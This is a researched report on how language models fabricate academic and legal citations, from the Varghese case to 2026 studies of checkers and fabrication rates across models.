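# Fabricated citations and legal authorities in language models, from GPT-3.5 to 2026

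## What a fabricated citation is and how a model comes to write one

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When asked for sources, it can cite a scientific paper or court decision that does not exist. Researchers mostly call this a hallucinated citation. The problem drew wide attention soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and invented references have since appeared in court filings and the proceedings of leading scientific conferences. This error is unusually easy to test for because anyone can look up the source.

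One fabricated citation appears in the bibliography of a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. The entry credits "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks" to Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang, with the year 2021 and an identifier on arXiv, the server where researchers post preprints. Much of this looks right because Wang, Bommasani and Hendrycks share their names with well-known researchers in the field, the title uses the vocabulary of its year, and the first digits of the identifier encode a month in 2021. However, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the identifier opens a real paper with a different title and entirely different authors.

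The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). ChatGPT produced it for a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit in a New York federal court, along with excerpts of the supposed decision, a docket number and a panel of three real appeals judges. Castel (2023), the judge in the suit, checked these details in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. The docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the cited page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different appeals court decided in 2019. One of the three judges sits on the Fifth Circuit, not the Eleventh, and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk found no party named Varghese in any case since 2010.

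### What identifies a source, and how a citation fails

A citation identifies a paper by its title, author list, journal or conference, year and, for most recent work, a DOI, which is a permanent code that a publisher registers for one publication. A citation to a US case gives the names of the parties, the court, the year and a page in a reporter, a series of volumes that collects decisions. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. The DOI or reporter page leads to one place, and the other details describe what should be there. In both fabricated citations above, the DOI or reporter page leads to a real document, but the other details match no real document, so a reader who only checks that the link opens will miss the fabrication.

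A real paper can have more than one correct reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) sampled 250 papers on quantum computing and found that 112 existed both as a journal article and as an arXiv preprint. A reference to the preprint is correct even though it differs from the journal's record.

The invented *Varghese* opinion cites other decisions, and those citations include all three kinds of bad citation. *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* is a fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist. No court ever decided that case, and the cited page contains *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. *In re BDC 56 LLC* is a corrupted citation, a reference to a real source with wrong details. The opinion cites it as a 2005 bankruptcy ruling from New Hampshire, but the Second Circuit issued it in 2003, and it appears in a different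 reporter. *Begier v. I.R.S.* is an unsupported citation, a reference to a real source that does not support the point it is cited for. Its name, volume, page and year are all correct, but the opinion cites it on the bankruptcy stay (the automatic halt that a bankruptcy puts on lawsuits), which the decision does not discuss. A citation can fit more than one category, as *BDC 56* does, because the real decision does not discuss the stay either.

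Researchers use different conventions to separate corrupted citations from fabricated ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, reproduces a reference whose title, venue and DOI all belong to a real paper, but whose listed authors are prominent scholars who did not write it. The audit counts this reference as hallucinated, though it is corrupted by the definitions above. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) accepted a work as real only if both title and authors matched or nearly matched, so they would have called the same reference fabricated. They treated a wrong journal name as only an error. For the benchmark *CiteAudit* (2026), researchers altered the title, the authors or some other detail of real references and labelled all of the results hallucinated.

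A model's reported "hallucination rate" depends heavily on which errors are counted. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which took its questions from American guidelines on orthopaedic surgery, found that 195 of 2,736 references were fabricated and that fewer than half of all the references were correct in every field. The model's rate could therefore be reported as about 7% or as more than 50%.

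### Writing a reference without looking anything up

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text. This model learns only to predict text. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns it into an assistant. It uses example answers, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high score. Some assistants also use retrieval, in which software looks up documents in a database or on the web and gives them to the model before or while it answers. An assistant can also abstain, which means declining to give a reference or saying that it knows of none.

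A language model without retrieval has no catalogue to search, so it writes a reference using only the numerical weights learned in training. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of the whole reference is therefore the product P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) and so on, where every factor also depends on the user's question and none measures whether the work exists.

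When a model writes a reference that begins with the authors, and its training text contains that entry thousands of times, nearly all the probability after the first surname falls on the true second surname, and the correct title follows in the same way. If the paper is obscure, or if no paper fits the request, the probability spreads over many surnames that are common in the field, and the model still picks one. Later tokens then have to fit what is already written, so the model adds a title that suits the topic, a venue that publishes such titles, and a plausible year. Each part is likely, but the combination may not match any real paper. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) manually inspected invented references and found real venues with titles that appear in no index, real surnames from a field in author lists that no paper has, invalid DOIs in a valid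 format, and titles a few words away from a genuine one.

Two of the citations inside *Varghese* have the right volume number but the wrong reporter. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, and the case is at 516 U.S. 217, but ChatGPT cited it as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision at 516 F.3d 1237. The real *BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111, but ChatGPT placed it at 330 B.R. 466. In both citations, the details after the volume number fit the wrong reporter instead of the real case. Castel (2023) pointed out in *Order to Show Cause* that the page given for *Zicherman* does hold a different Eleventh Circuit decision from 2008. Two citations cannot establish a cause, but a model would produce this pattern if it recalled the volume number and then added details that were likely for that number.

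Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured how recall varies across the fields of a reference. They had nine open models write 108,000 references on computer-science topics without lookup, then checked each field against the OpenAlex index, using a web search for doubtful entries. Every model got the author list wrong more often than any other field. When asked for fifteen references, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got the title right 40.2% of the time, the year 40.6%, the authors 13.1% and the whole reference 8.0%. Citation style made no measurable difference.

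Asking for more references can make a model less accurate. In one study, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct got 55.2% of titles right when asked for five references and 34.4% when asked for fifteen. Across the study, the first two entries in a list were the most accurate. The models seem to write down the few works they have a firm record of, then keep adding entries because the request asks for more.

Studies of OpenAI's models appear to contradict the finding about authors. Walters and Wilder found wrong author names in only 6% of GPT-4's real references. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that among GPT-4o's real references, DOIs were wrong most often (36.2%) and author lists least often (14.9%). Much of the conflict probably comes from which references were checked. Both studies looked for errors only in references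 already judged real, and Walters and Wilder judged a reference real only if its authors were right or nearly right, so their error count excluded references with invented authors. Chen and colleagues checked the fields of every reference their models wrote. Their models were also fairly small open ones, which may recall less.

A model has to fill in more of a citation when its training text mentions the work less often. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for references without lookup. The models gave unmatched references 55.0% of the time when asked for "seminal" papers and 74.1% of the time when asked for recent ones. Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with web search and found that field accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for much-cited ones, though search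 engines' slow indexing of the newest papers may explain part of that gap.

### References that recur

If a model invents a reference by sampling from many likely strings, it should rarely produce the same one twice, while a real reference it has learned well should recur. Naser's audit of ten models tests this with 69,557 references and three runs of each prompt. Titles that only one model named matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models named and 95.6% for those that three or more named. Within a single model, references that appeared in only one run matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two of the three runs.

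The contrast is probably overstated. In one part of the experiment, the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt. These papers are presumably real, and several models will pick the same ones, which raises both agreement and the match rate. The pooled data seem to include these picks, since 41.7% of all references failed to match, a lower share than for either kind of recall request. Naser does not give the agreement figures for free recall alone. The result is still in the direction that the token-by-token account predicts, as is the result of an older experiment with a different design (described below).

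Naser also concludes that requests for citations induce fabrication and that models have no intrinsic tendency to fabricate, but the support for this is weaker. It rests on a control condition in which 3,030 answers contained no formal citations. But the instructions for that condition were not to cite papers, authors or references, so this result was to be expected. The recall prompts, by contrast, required at least eight papers, which left the models little room to abstain even though they were also instructed to cite only papers they were confident existed.

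Invented citations do not usually recur, but one from the NeurIPS set did. Ansari traced this citation, to a non-existent computer-vision paper, to an early version of another preprint, whose bibliography contained the same false entry. Ansari infers that a model learned the entry from its training text and reproduced it, although copying from one bibliography to the other would leave the same evidence. If the inference is right, models can repeat a false reference as consistently as a true one once it enters the literature, and comparing their answers would no longer expose it.

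Naser also sorted the unmatched references by how closely each resembled the nearest real work, using a score that combines title, authors and year. Of these references, 6.0% resembled nothing in the indexes and 4.7% only distantly resembled a real work. Another 31% were near misses, which Naser reads as garbled versions of real titles. The remaining 58.3% narrowly missed the threshold for a match and were probably real works, since a search-enabled model checked 75 of them and judged 71 genuine. The audit's main figures count this last group as "hallucinated". Accepting it as real cuts the unmatched share of the whole dataset from about 42% to about 17%.

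A similarity score is not enough to support Naser's conclusion that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, give the example of "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", an invented title that shares most of its words with a real one about grid computing. If the year also happened to fit, such a title would be counted as a near miss, although no such paper exists. Ansari sorted 100 bad citations from NeurIPS papers by hand and classed 66 of them as total fabrications. Human checkers had already removed the harmless mismatches from that sample, so Ansari's count conflicts with Naser's less than it seems to.

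The mix of failures also varies between models. Distant resemblances made up 37% of the failures for GPT-5-mini and 29% for GPT-5-nano, compared with 1 to 3% for nearly all the others. Naser suspects a different mechanism in these two models, but the audit cannot identify it.

### Asking the model about its own reference

Asking a chatbot whether a citation is real is an unreliable way to check it. The lawyer in *Mata* asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. Walters and Wilder cite several early studies in which ChatGPT answered such questions wrongly.

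Agrawal and colleagues tried a less direct method, based on the police practice of questioning witnesses separately and asking open questions. They had each of six models name five works on each of 200 computer-science topics, and used an exact-title web search to decide which of each model's 1,000 titles were real. For the direct test, they asked the model ten times whether the work existed and took the share of "yes" answers. For the indirect test, they asked it in three separate sessions who had written the work, then had the same model rate how much the lists of names overlapped. In their example, a model answers that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as its authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

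Both tests worked fairly well for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.878 for the author questions and 0.887 for the best direct question. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random real title above a random invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The author questions did better than the direct ones for GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither test did well for the smaller Llama models.

The test's failures come from the same process that writes the references. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. When an invented title is close enough to a famous one, the model can give the same likely author each time, which looks like a consistent memory. The test also wrongly flags real papers as fabricated when the model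 can produce their titles but not their authors.

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models have more information about which references are real than their answers use, so part of the fault may lie in how the models generate text rather than in what they have learned. This early work covered only computer science and models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the researchers call their procedure too expensive to be practical.

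Chen and colleagues have since looked for that information inside a model. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct process references it had written, and trained linear classifiers, or probes, to detect from its internal activations whether a given field, such as author or title, was wrong. On topics the probes had not seen, they reached AUCs between 0.812 and 0.922, depending on the field. Probes trained on one field and tested on another performed close to chance, with AUCs from 0.46 to 0.59. The model therefore seems to represent errors in each field separately, with no general marker for an invented reference.

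It is less clear that a model "knows" in any useful sense. The probes read activations over text already on the page, so they do not show that the information was there in time to prevent the mistake. They might also respond to how familiar a name is, whether or not it belongs to the paper. Chen and colleagues provide some further evidence from an intervention on a small set of neurons (single units inside the network) whose activity correlated with wrong fields. Amplifying these neurons increased errors and suppressing them improved accuracy, while switching off random neurons did not improve it.

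## How a citation is checked

A language model's answers about its own references are unreliable, so checking a citation means searching outside the model. Finding a well-indexed source takes seconds. Showing that a source does not exist takes longer, because an empty search may only mean that the index is incomplete. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from the 2021 OSDI conference. Neither Google Scholar nor DBLP, a computer science index, listed the cited paper. The researchers then checked the conference's complete proceedings to confirm that it did not exist.

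### From a reference to a verdict

An automatic checker parses the reference, queries several indexes, scores the closest match and compares that score with a threshold. People then examine the doubtful cases. Xu and colleagues built one such checker, CiteVerifier, and ran it on 2.2 million references from papers at machine-learning and security conferences.

Parsing splits the raw text of a reference into title, authors, year and venue. Text extracted from a PDF contains misread characters and stray hyphens, and a garbled title will match nothing. CiteVerifier uses a standard parser called GROBID and has a language model parse the reference again if GROBID fails.

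It then searches for the title among references it has already checked, then in DBLP, then Google Scholar, then the open web, and stops at the first match. If none of them has a match, the language model parses the original text again, in case the first parse was wrong, and the search repeats.

CiteVerifier scores only the title, using Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. A reference passes if its similarity to the best match is above 0.9, which allows for one or two wrong words in a long title. The researchers justified this threshold by showing that only 0.4% of titles cited in real papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of titles written by models.

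CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants checked each one at least twice over about a month. They traced 1,301 to real publications and found that another 490 pointed to websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. Of the remaining 739, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. Only these 739 flags, fewer than three in ten, were correct, even with a threshold that almost all real references pass.

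The researchers also checked 400 references that CiteVerifier had passed and found no bad ones, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,000 bad references in a set of this size. A check on titles alone also cannot detect invented authors.

### What a match score lets through

Naser's audit scored authors and years as well as titles. It looked up each reference in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and computed

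score = 100 × (0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year),

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The title part is the number of words that the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. A reference that scores 80 or more in any index counts as real. Scores from 65 to 79 are "probable" matches, the narrow misses that the audit counts as hallucinated.

The table applies this formula to two hypothetical references and two that Xu and colleagues found in published papers, assuming that the authors and year match fully for the latter two.

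| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact title and year, wholly invented authors | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 80 | Real |
| Eight-word title with two words replaced | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 76 | Hallucinated |
| "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 86 | Real |
| "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" | 0.14–0.20 | 1 | 1 | 48–52 | Hallucinated |

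The AugMix paper exists, but its title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". CiteVerifier flagged the reference that Naser's formula would pass. The wrong title may have come from the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, and not from a language model. The "Twin-systems" paper is also real, but whoever cited it shortened a very long title. (Its score depends on whether the software splits hyphenated words.)

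A reference loses only 20 points for invented authors, so it can still pass if everything else is right. This scoring poorly matches how models fail, because Chen and colleagues found that their models got authors wrong more often than any other field. Raising the threshold to 81 would catch these references, but it would also reject more real works with small errors in the title.

Naser also used the search-enabled model that checked the narrow misses to look for samples of the other references. It classified as real all 75 sampled references that scored 80 or more, and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. Wrongly passed references may therefore be rare in these data, though a sample of 75 could easily include none even if 2 or 3% of the passed references were fabricated.

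### How well automatic checkers do

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared checkers on 2,526 references, and most of the bad ones were made by altering real entries. They also tested some checkers on real ChatGPT output, using references that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. They kept 341 journal articles from that set, 169 of them bad. They left out books, book chapters and websites because database tools cannot resolve them. They also left out articles whose only fault was a wrong year, volume or page.

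Their own tool, bibtex-updater, uses fixed rules to compare a reference with bibliographic databases. It caught 99.0% of the bad references from GPT-3.5 and 84.1% of those from GPT-4. The rate was lower for GPT-4 because that model invented fewer articles and made more subtle mistakes in citing real ones. The tool caught all 139 invented articles, but only 10 of 13 real articles with wrong titles and 3 of 12 with wrong authors. It often misses wrong authors because it finds the real article by its title and then accepts the record without rechecking the authors.

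The claim that anyone can check a citation therefore holds up well for invented journal articles. It is harder to catch corrupted citations and to avoid false alarms. Bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 7.6% of the good references in this set over details such as subtitles, punctuation, and online versus print years.

False alarms matter because most references are good. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of references are bad, or 20 in every 1,000. On their main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro working from memory caught 47.6% of bad references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of good ones. Out of 1,000 references, it would flag about 10 bad ones and 49 good ones, so about one flag in six would be right. GPT-5.1 with access to three indexes caught 96.7% of bad references but wrongly flagged 47.8% of good ones, so it would flag about 19 bad ones and 468 good ones.

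The assumed 2% may also be far too high for published papers. Xu and colleagues confirmed about one bad reference in 3,000. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of good references would raise about 150 false alarms for each bad reference. CiteVerifier's false alarms came to less than 0.1% of all references, so people could review them all.

CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack some real papers, so a checker that flags a reference whenever any one of them has no match will flag many good references. When Kim and colleagues applied this rule to stored search results, it wrongly flagged 73% of good references. Flagging only references missing from every index cut this to 5%. The second rule misses more corrupted citations, because the real works they refer to do appear in the indexes, so a checker also has to look for details that contradict the record.

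Their best results came from running bibtex-updater first and passing only its uncertain cases to a language model with search tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this combination caught 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of good ones. The researchers treat this performance as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucination. If flags on certain real works cited with wrong details count as false positives, bibtex-updater does better alone.

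### Language models as judges

Xu and colleagues also asked 13 models to judge 100 references from their audit, half of them valid, with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The average accuracy was 38%, although guessing would give about 50%. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, with 56%, and it did so by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. The published results give ERNIE 100% "precision" on invalid references, but that figure is its recall, the share of invalid references it rejected. Its precision, the share of its rejections that were right, was 50 out of 94, or 53%.

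Claude Sonnet 4 got 27 of the 100 right, which is too far below chance to be explained by ignorance alone. If all its answers were usable, giving the opposite answers would have scored 73.

The labels may be part of the cause. The prompt required models to answer "true" only if the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate. The audit mainly checked whether a work could be traced, so some references labelled valid may have had a wrong year or venue. A model that correctly answered "false" for one of these would have been marked wrong.

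The choice of references may matter more. The valid ones had been verified by hand, and if they came from the references CiteVerifier had flagged, they were unusually hard to find. Some of the audit's invalid references were easy to find. For example, Google Scholar shows 220 citations of the AugMix paper under its wrong title. A model relying on web search could therefore misclassify both kinds.

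Scoring unusable answers as wrong would also lower the results. Two of the models often broke the required format when the researchers had them write references. But Claude Sonnet 4 never did, and it was the least accurate judge, so formatting errors probably don't fully explain the low results.

HALLMARK's results suggest that 38% is not a good general estimate. On the real ChatGPT references, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 86.5% of the bad ones without lookup and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the good ones, excluding 15 references on which it gave no verdict. Other models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 29.0%, while Qwen3-235B caught 97.6% but flagged 86% of the good references. Many models tend to reject unfamiliar papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of good references on the main test and 75.9% on a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, which postdate its training data.

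### Why case law is harder

The closest legal counterpart to HALLMARK is *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), from Princeton. The researchers took 1,000 passages from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 statements, written by language models, of what a case had decided. They then gave GPT-5 tools to search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and had it look for the errors.

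GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8% and an F1 score of 60.5%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.605 × 0.828 / (1.656 − 0.605) ≈ 0.477,

which agrees with the reported 47.6% apart from rounding. More than half of its flags were therefore wrong. Precision would probably be lower still on ordinary briefs, where errors are much rarer than in the test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8, made fewer false accusations, with a precision of 76.1%, but it caught only 62.8% of the errors.

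In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report GPT-5's recall for each type of error. GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation and 97.1% of citations whose case name and reporter page belonged to different cases. A database lookup is enough to find both kinds of error. It caught 84.0% of misstated holdings and 82.6% of misquotations, which require the text of the opinion to check. It caught only 18.2% of citations to the wrong page within an opinion. Free databases generally lack the official page numbers, because these come from commercial publishers' editions.

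US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. Many are "unpublished", meaning the court did not select them for a reporter, so they have no volume and page to look up. Lawyers often cite them by a number from Westlaw, a subscription database. One lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* as "2019 WL 1396975", a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A reader without a subscription may have no direct way to discover the mismatch. PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial services routinely bill up to $100 per query.

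These gaps also mislead automatic checkers. CourtListener returned nothing for 129 correct citations in the test. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 24.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 24 of them through other sources and left 60 undecided. That is the right response to missing evidence, but a person must then check those citations. A lookup may also fail because of an ordinary human mistake. The Princeton agent found more than ten typing errors in the original briefs, including one that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* to volume 216 of the reporter instead of 276.

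Much of this difficulty comes from how the US publishes its law, as a comparison with Canada shows. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers every jurisdiction there and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One tribunal said that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow access by automated agents, so an open-source checker cannot use it.

US courts have more citations to check. Liu and colleagues combined their own search with other public collections and identified over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations. The share from self-represented litigants, who rarely have access to commercial databases, has risen every year.

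They also gave 92 drafting requests, modelled on such filings, to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reporter page. The rate fell from around 25% of citations for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 named had been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Checking a document can therefore take more work even when the error rate is lower, because there are more citations and each is harder to find.

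### What each kind of check costs

CiteVerifier, Naser's score and HALLMARK all test whether a source exists and, to varying degrees, whether its details are right, but none tests whether the source supports the claim. A citation to a real source that does not support the claim, such as the one to *Begier v. I.R.S.* in the invented *Varghese* opinion, would pass such a check.

Checking by machine whether a reference exists is fast and cheap. Naser's lookups took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference across the three indexes. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 references costs $1.55 with GPT-5.1 working from memory, $5.61 with the same model searching three indexes, and $13.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 using bibtex-updater as a tool. Bibtex-updater alone costs nothing in model fees. Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the reference. It reached an AUC of 0.876,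 or 0.834 on references from models left out of its training. This is accurate enough to decide which references to check first, but not to reject a reference.

Human review takes far longer than checking by software. In Xu and colleagues' audit, sixteen assistants spent a month reviewing the flagged references that software had failed to settle. That comes to about an hour per reference if they worked full time, though they may have worked less.

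Checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for requires a person or program to read the full text. GPT-5 took an average of 16.9 steps for each passage in the Princeton test, although a typical passage had only two citations. Nearly half of its actions were searches within opinions it had already found. In 36.7% of the passages, it reached its limit of 30 steps, sometimes before it had checked every citation. These passages were short, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

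## Rates of invented academic references, GPT-3.5 to 2026

Many researchers have measured how often models invent references, because a reference's existence is the easiest thing about it to check. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an invented reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses.

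The first and last of these figures are nearly the same, but that doesn't mean models failed to improve. The 2026 figure is an average over 26 models, some of them very small. The worst, Ministral 3B, invented 98.4% of its references. The first and last studies also used different tasks, and the tasks in the studies between them vary just as much.

### What the models had to do

An essay gives a model the most freedom to choose which papers to cite, so it can stick to famous ones. Linardon and colleagues, in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for literature reviews of about 2,000 words with at least 20 citations, much as Walters and Wilder had done. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, allowed less choice by testing how well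 ChatGPT and Google's Bard could replicate systematic reviews that people had already conducted.

Other researchers asked for lists. Naser asked for at least eight papers on each topic, and Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 at a time. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked for ten papers from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes). They switched browsing off and told the models not to fabricate. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), thirteen librarians asked six chat tools for articles on two medical subjects.

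Topaz and colleagues set the narrowest task, which was to find a paper that fitted one particular sentence. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the researchers had already identified the missing reference as fabricated, so for some of these there may be no suitable paper to find. The models rarely produced the same fake reference, and their titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

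The table lists the studies roughly in the order in which the researchers ran their tests.

| Study | Models | Task | References | Lookup | Counted as false | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Short literature reviews | 636 | Off | No real work with matching title and authors | 55%, 18% |
| Ettien and colleagues | ChatGPT, several versions | Articles on two medical subjects | 177 | Not controlled | No matching source | About 70% |
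| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Six reviews on mental disorders | 176 | Not stated | No real work with closely matching title and authors | 19.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models | Lists of 10 to 30 in computer science | 331,809 | Off and on, pooled | Title similarity of 0.9 or less | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| Naser | 10 models | Lists of at least 8, plus choices from a supplied list | 69,557 | Off | Match score below 80 | 11.4% to 56.8% |
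| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Support for advice on orthopaedic treatment | 2,736 | Available, use not recorded | Non-existent, or not in PubMed | 7.1% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4 | Ten recent papers per topic | 300 | Off | In none of the databases searched | 27%, 8%, 50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models | One missing reference per passage | 24,518 responses | Off | Title in none of four indexes | 10.2% to 98.4% |

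A study's publication date is a poor guide to which models it covers. The librarians' paper came out in October 2026, but they ran their sessions in August and September 2024, on versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced. Their 70% figure therefore belongs with the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, not at the end of the series.

### One model, several rates

GPT-4o-mini's rate of invented references varies widely between tests. It invented 83.4% of the references that Topaz and colleagues requested. In Naser's audit, 45.3% of its references failed to match a real work, or 16.7% with a looser threshold. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that an earlier orthopaedic study by McCavitt and colleagues found a fabrication rate of 7.9%.

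The later orthopaedic study measured a rate of 7.1% for ChatGPT-5. Its researchers warn against treating this as a slight improvement on the earlier 7.9%, because the prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions all differed. ChatGPT-5 could also search the web, and nobody recorded when it did, so the 7.1% can't be compared with a rate for a model working from memory.

Results for the full GPT-4o vary just as widely. It invented 19.9% of references in Linardon and colleagues' reviews and 35.9% in Topaz and colleagues' test. Asai and colleagues (2026) also tested it for their *Nature* paper on OpenScholar, a system that searches the literature before it answers. They asked GPT-4o to cite recent work in fields such as computer science and biomedicine (Turner, 2026), and it hallucinated citations about 78–90% of the time (Nature Asia).

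Several other models appear in more than one of the large studies. The next table gives Naser's rates at the strict threshold of 80 and the looser one of 65, which counts probable matches as real.

| Model | Naser, 80 or more | Naser, 65 or more | Xu and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% | – | 83.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% | – | 81.4% |
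| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% | 43.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | – | 32.7% |

Even the ranking of models depends on the study and the threshold used. In Xu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.1 looks about three times as reliable as Llama 4 Maverick, but in Topaz and colleagues' test the two are only four points apart. DeepSeek is also slightly ahead under Naser's stricter threshold, while Maverick is ahead under the looser one.

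Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in the table that did better on Topaz and colleagues' test than on Naser's stricter measure, perhaps partly because it declined 14.9% of Topaz and colleagues' prompts, whereas Naser's instructions called for at least eight papers. The threshold also matters. Lowering it cuts Haiku 4.5's rate by 34 percentage points and puts all ten of Naser's models between 9.3% and 23.8%.

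The rate of invented references can vary as much by subject as by model. In Linardon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which both have less published research. For binge eating disorder, it invented 6 of 36 references in a general review and 11 of 24 in a narrower review of digital treatments. The general review had the higher rate for body dysmorphic disorder.

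The larger studies found similar differences between fields. The ten models Naser tested failed least often on language processing and AI (26.6%) and most often on structural engineering (50.1%). In Xu and colleagues' test, the average rate across models ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest overall rate, at 2.6% in computer vision but 52.5% in the miscellaneous category of computer science.

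Small samples also make the rates noisier. Seifi and Seyfi collected only ten references per model on each topic. Grok-4 got all ten right on refractory intracranial pressure but invented nine of ten on the complications of a type of brain haemorrhage.

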